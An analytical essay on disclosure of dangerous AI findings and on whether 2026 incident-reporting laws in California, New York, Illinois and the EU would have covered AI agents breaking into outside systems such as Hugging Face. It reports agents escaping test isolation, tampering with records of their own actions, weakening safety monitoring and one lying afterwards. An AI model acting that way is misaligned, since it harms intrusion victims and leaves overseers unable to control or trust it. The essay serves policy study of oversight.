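The best-known criticism is *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. It accepts that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but objects that outsiders saw only the successes. Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with 89% of Mythos's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but it didn't report how often the model raised a false alarm.

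False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 contain a serious flaw. A model that catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 5% of the sound functions will raise 518 alarms, and fewer than 4% of them will be real. Such a model would still be valuable to a company with plenty of experts to check the alarms, but much less so to an attacker working alone. Without knowing Mythos's false-alarm rate, outsiders could not judge how dangerous it was.

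The other main objection was that 50 organisations couldn't supply enough specialists. Large software companies know browsers and operating systems well, but not the software in pacemakers, power stations or regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could combine that knowledge with the model's general skill. Schneier therefore wanted academics and specialists in those fields to have access. He also objected to a private company deciding whose systems got defended first.

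Schneier also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. How much this proves depends on whether those models had to search whole programs or only examine code already known to be flawed. If smaller models can find the flaws by searching whole programs, the restriction gave little protection, though it also did little harm to defenders outside the programme.

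Anthropic has since widened access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November, announced one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This answers part of the objection about specialists, though Anthropic still decides whom to accept.

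There is some evidence that the restrictions and safeguards work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. But these models were available for only part of that time, and the report covers only the most notable misuse that Anthropic detected. The US agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its own model, so a restricted release may give only a short head start.

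### From a dangerous detail to a silent company

All these arguments justify withholding particular details from particular people, but not complete silence. Developers have often given useful warnings while leaving out the dangerous details.

A summary of a dangerous result is sometimes enough to warn others. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed the goal of an AI system for designing safe drugs. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers published the warning without the list of molecules, so other drug designers learned that their own systems might do the same without a poisoner learning much about what to make.

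Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It described its new safeguards and gave some test results, but no instructions for making the weapons. Publishing the missing false-alarm rate for Mythos would have been even safer, because nobody can find the flaws from a percentage.

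A private report works better than a public one when even the summary needs dangerous detail to be useful. A government laboratory that wants to know which step a model can explain in making a pathogen has to see the model's answers, but the public does not. Charnock and colleagues' proposals for internal deployment follow the same principle.

Delaying publication works when the danger is temporary. Anthropic published its misuse report after stopping the operations the report describes. By then the attackers had lost the accounts involved, and other developers could still look for similar behaviour on their own systems.

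A company can also commit itself to a later disclosure. It writes down what it knows, adds some random text and publishes a hash, a short string computed from the document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, and the random text stops attackers from checking guesses against it. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document hasn't changed. Anthropic used this method for some unfixed flaws that Mythos found. The method proves what the company knew when it published the hash, but not that it has disclosed everything it knew.

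Some secrets cannot be safely summarized. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning but showed that training a model to reason at length worked very well, so rivals knew which approach to pursue. If the most valuable fact about a method is that it works, even a one-sentence summary gives it away. METR had the same problem when it tried to describe some of Anthropic's redactions.

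But the warnings that could have mattered most in 2026 didn't need to include model weights, reasoning worth distilling or instructions for making a weapon. In May, for example, OpenAI could have told other developers about its agents' message board and internet access, and withheld only the flaw in the server software until JFrog fixed it.

### Who counts as trusted

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public might get a summary, regulators and auditors the full report, and a few vetted experts the most dangerous material. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as part of improving estimates of AI risk. It offers a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but somebody has to decide who belongs in each tier.

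An early attempt to withhold methods in biology failed over who should receive them. In 2011, after two teams had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. Officials planned to send them privately to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to choose those scientists and deliver the methods. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published the work in full.

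Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a document, the chance that it leaks within a year is about 10% with 10 recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. The broader access Schneier requests would therefore increase the risk of a leak.

Sharing with the wrong people does less harm when they get access to a service rather than a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta couldn't take them back. If Anthropic gives the wrong organisation access to Mythos, it can close the account, although it can't undo whatever the organisation has already done with the model. Developers can therefore be fairly generous with hosted access, but should be much stricter about documents and weights.

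A company that chooses its own trusted experts may prefer friendly ones. A government may exclude people for political reasons, or favour firms from its own country. Brundage and colleagues would have an accreditation programme decide which auditors to trust, with a separate body that could withdraw accreditation. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

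Confidential information has leaked from that board. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some came from former board employees who had joined KPMG, and others from a current employee who hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors, in either direction. A waiting period would have made job offers less useful to KPMG, but an employee who expects to move later can still leak information.

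## Would present reporting laws have revealed the incidents?

A reporting law limits a company's choice of who learns about an incident, because legislators decide what it must report, to whom and by when. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had such a requirement for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three US states have since passed their own.

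California's SB 53 was already in force when AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its history). So does most of Illinois's SB 315, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. No federal law clearly requires companies to report that their agents have broken into someone else's system.

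### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

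| Kind of incident | What must be true | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | It "results in death or bodily injury" | No known theft of weights, and nobody hurt |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below the threshold |
| Loss of control | It causes "death or bodily injury" | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
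| Deception | The model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Under a literal reading, a developer wouldn't have to report that a spy agency had copied the weights of the world's strongest model unless somebody got hurt.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois define the term identically. They doubt that the Hugging Face intrusion met every condition to count as deception. The test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve their task.

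The case for deception has become stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, because the agents also tried to tamper with records of their own actions. The remaining condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they thought the hardest to meet because the damage was small. A prosecutor could reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, so the agents did on a smaller scale what the law treats as a possible cause of catastrophe. Both readings seem reasonable, and the company has to choose between them within days. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often can't know whether an incident reveals a greater risk until somebody has done the investigation that the report is supposed to make possible.

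The closest match in 2026 may be the two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. But OpenAI says the agents took routine instructions as permission, so they may not have needed to deceive anyone, although one of them did lie afterwards.

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days, but when the clock starts could matter more than the length of the deadline. In Illinois it starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the New York governor's memo on the agreed amendments, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it starts with the developer's "determination" that one has occurred. Under that wording, a company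 that never decides whether what it saw was an incident has no deadline. In May, OpenAI staff saw agents online without permission, but nobody seems to have determined that this was an incident of any particular kind.

### What the EU counts as serious

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the clause). Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

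- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't obviously fit any of them. However, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, also covers such breaches and gives companies five days to report them. The limit for other incidents ranges from two to 15 days. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

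A more basic objection is that the Act may not apply to tests at all. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duties in Article 55 apply only after that. He considers this gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He says aviation handles this better because independent accident investigators also cover test flights.

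*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and this could support the claim that the incident was reportable. If every agent had run on the unreleased model, the argument for an exemption would be stronger, even though the victim would have suffered the same intrusion.

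California's law is better on this point. Its definition of an incident covers unreleased models, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

### Was a report due?

The table applies the two laws that were in force. The deadlines run from the day the developer recognised what had happened, and would apply only if the case was reportable.

| Case | California: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | EU: AI Office, 5 days under the code for a cybersecurity breach |
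|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Arguable; 4 August | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it; 25 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Probably not; 8 August | Possibly; 29 July |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI: tests with Irregular | Probably not; mid-August | Possibly; early August |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | No; exact date of recognition unclear | Doubtful |
| OpenAI: German wiki | No; date unclear | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it |
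| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | No | Very unlikely |
| OpenAI: agents that weakened monitoring | Arguable; dates unclear | Doubtful |

Neither law would have revealed the Hugging Face incident sooner, because OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Anthropic published its three incidents on 30 July, one day after the EU code's deadline and nine days before California's. A deadline would have made more difference to Google, which, according to Fischer and Presta, disclosed its three break-ins only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It would also have helped with the Medicare portal. But California's definition almost certainly covers neither case, so the law fits best where the company was already going to disclose the incident.

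A wider definition might have caught the early signs at OpenAI. Suppose a law had required developers to report any agent that gets online without permission or takes over a server. These would have been the deadlines:

| What OpenAI staff saw | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents online, 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| Agents reaching other machines, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
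| Server taken over, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

The agents extracted their first secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so a 15-day reporting limit would have been too slow for either of the later alerts. Even a report on 8 July would have prevented the intrusion only if an official had understood it straight away and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review such reports but doesn't give it the power to halt a test.

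Two other provisions of SB 53 could have revealed something about the incidents. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary sent in early July could have mentioned the message board if the people who wrote the assessment had known about it, though at OpenAI they probably wouldn't have. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated" might be open to challenge under this rule, but the state would have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk and not just an embarrassing fault.

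### The AI Office asks for more

The EU inquiry has moved slowly and is easy to overstate. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had sent information requests to dozens of companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

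In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

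The Commission hasn't formally opened an investigation, although Fischer and Presta describe this as one. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. Her account, which draws on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, suggests that the Commission may treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would be one way around the exemption for testing, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

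OpenAI has also reported the German wiki incident. *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, in The Next Web, notes that the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". Constantin observes that the incident doesn't fit cleanly into either of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm. When the definition is this unclear, the developer largely decides for itself what is reportable. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

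### Australia and the White House accord

According to Fischer and Presta, after OpenAI discovered that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The notice came roughly three months after the breach, so OpenAI withheld what it knew for about one of those months and was unaware of the breach for the rest. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

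None of the four laws would have helped Australia much, because nobody was hurt and a report under California's law would have gone to the state's emergency office rather than the Australian government. Information Age reported that by November the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI.

In the United States, President Trump released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta count it as self-governance, alongside voluntary reports like OpenAI's. An audit could uncover a break-in that a company had missed or kept quiet, but that depends on whether the auditors look at test records and whom they may tell. Committing to controls and audits also doesn't oblige a company to warn a victim within days.

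### The case for near misses, and three worries

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an event to depend on how much it would teach governments and the public about the risks. They would require reports of surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and failures of safety measures. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if they did no harm. They argue that this needn't be burdensome because existing laws require so little detail. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether it involved internal use. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items for New York.

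One worry is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. In Anthropic's search, 6 of 141,006 test runs involved a break-in, or about 43 per million. Suppose that for every such run, there are 100 in which an agent does something less serious but still unauthorised, and that a developer makes a million runs a month. The developer would then file about 4,300 reports a month. Reading this one developer's reports, at an hour each, would take 27 people working full time. Küsters describes the same difficulty inside OpenAI, where a warning sign that appears across millions of records is useless as an alarm.

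Most of this problem disappears if developers report causes instead of runs. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, which all came from one faulty set-up at Irregular. If four developers had reported that fault separately, a regulator might even have noticed what the reports had in common, though the present forms have no question about which supplier ran the test.

Aviation is the usual model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports to a NASA programme that removes their names and publishes many of the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty. The programme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Copying this programme for AI would be harder because there are only a handful of leading developers, and readers would know who had written a report about an agent attacking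 a model-hosting site even with the name removed.

The regulator itself could also leak the reports. In January 2024, hackers got into a system in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, but couldn't rule it out. A stolen California incident report would do little harm, since a short plain statement needn't explain how to repeat the attack. The fuller reports that Arnold and Llerena want, with details of safeguards and how the agents escaped, would be more useful to a thief. SB 53 restricts access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, which reduces the risk of leaks but also makes it less likely that the right expert will read them.

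The last worry is that lawyers will write the reports, and there is good evidence for this from ordinary cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, and found that lawyers often told investigators not to put their findings in writing, in case someone suing the company obtained them. Mandatory reports could make this worse if every sentence might become evidence. The Commission has tried to reduce this fear by saying that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes. But it can also fine companies for supplying incomplete information, which encourages them to have lawyers approve every sentence.

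I think a two-stage report would deal with much of this. Within days, the company would send a brief notice of the facts it is sure of, followed later by an explanation. A lawyer has less to soften in a notice of whose system an agent entered and when. Arnold and Llerena suggest such a notice for cases where a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, and the EU code already separates the initial report from the final one.

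### Who gets to read the reports

A report that only a regulator reads can't do the same work as one that everyone reads:

| Arrangement | Who sees the report | Harm it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services, which may tell other parts of government | Government acting on false beliefs |
| New York | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The same |
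| Illinois | The emergency agency and the Attorney General; later, the public sees redacted audits | The same, and flaws that the company leaves unfixed |
| EU | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same as Illinois, with fines as added pressure |
| White House accord | Presumably the auditors | Unfixed flaws, if the audits are thorough |
| OpenAI's own disclosure procedure | Everyone | Other developers repeating the failure, too few people looking for flaws, and false beliefs among rivals and governments |

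Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* describes the New York office, which did not yet have a name when the firm wrote. In Illinois, an auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and could therefore find an incident that the developer should have reported. But the audit requirement takes effect later than the rest of the law.

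California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The office that receives them may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't list other developers or the owner of the system that an agent broke into. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened or whether nothing met the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". The state will review some of the law's definitions every year, such as "frontier model", but not that one.

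Anyone may report an incident to the California office, including a victim or a researcher who finds thousands of strange posts on a wiki. That could help when the developer hasn't noticed the problem, though the office isn't required to review these reports as it is with reports from developers.

None of these reports has to go to the victim. Ordinary breach-notification laws don't ensure that the victim is told either, because they mostly protect personal data, and most of the break-ins reported in 2026 didn't expose any. A duty to tell a system's owner within 72 hours of learning that an agent had entered it wouldn't require anyone to define a catastrophe. Under that duty, Australia would have been warned about four weeks sooner.
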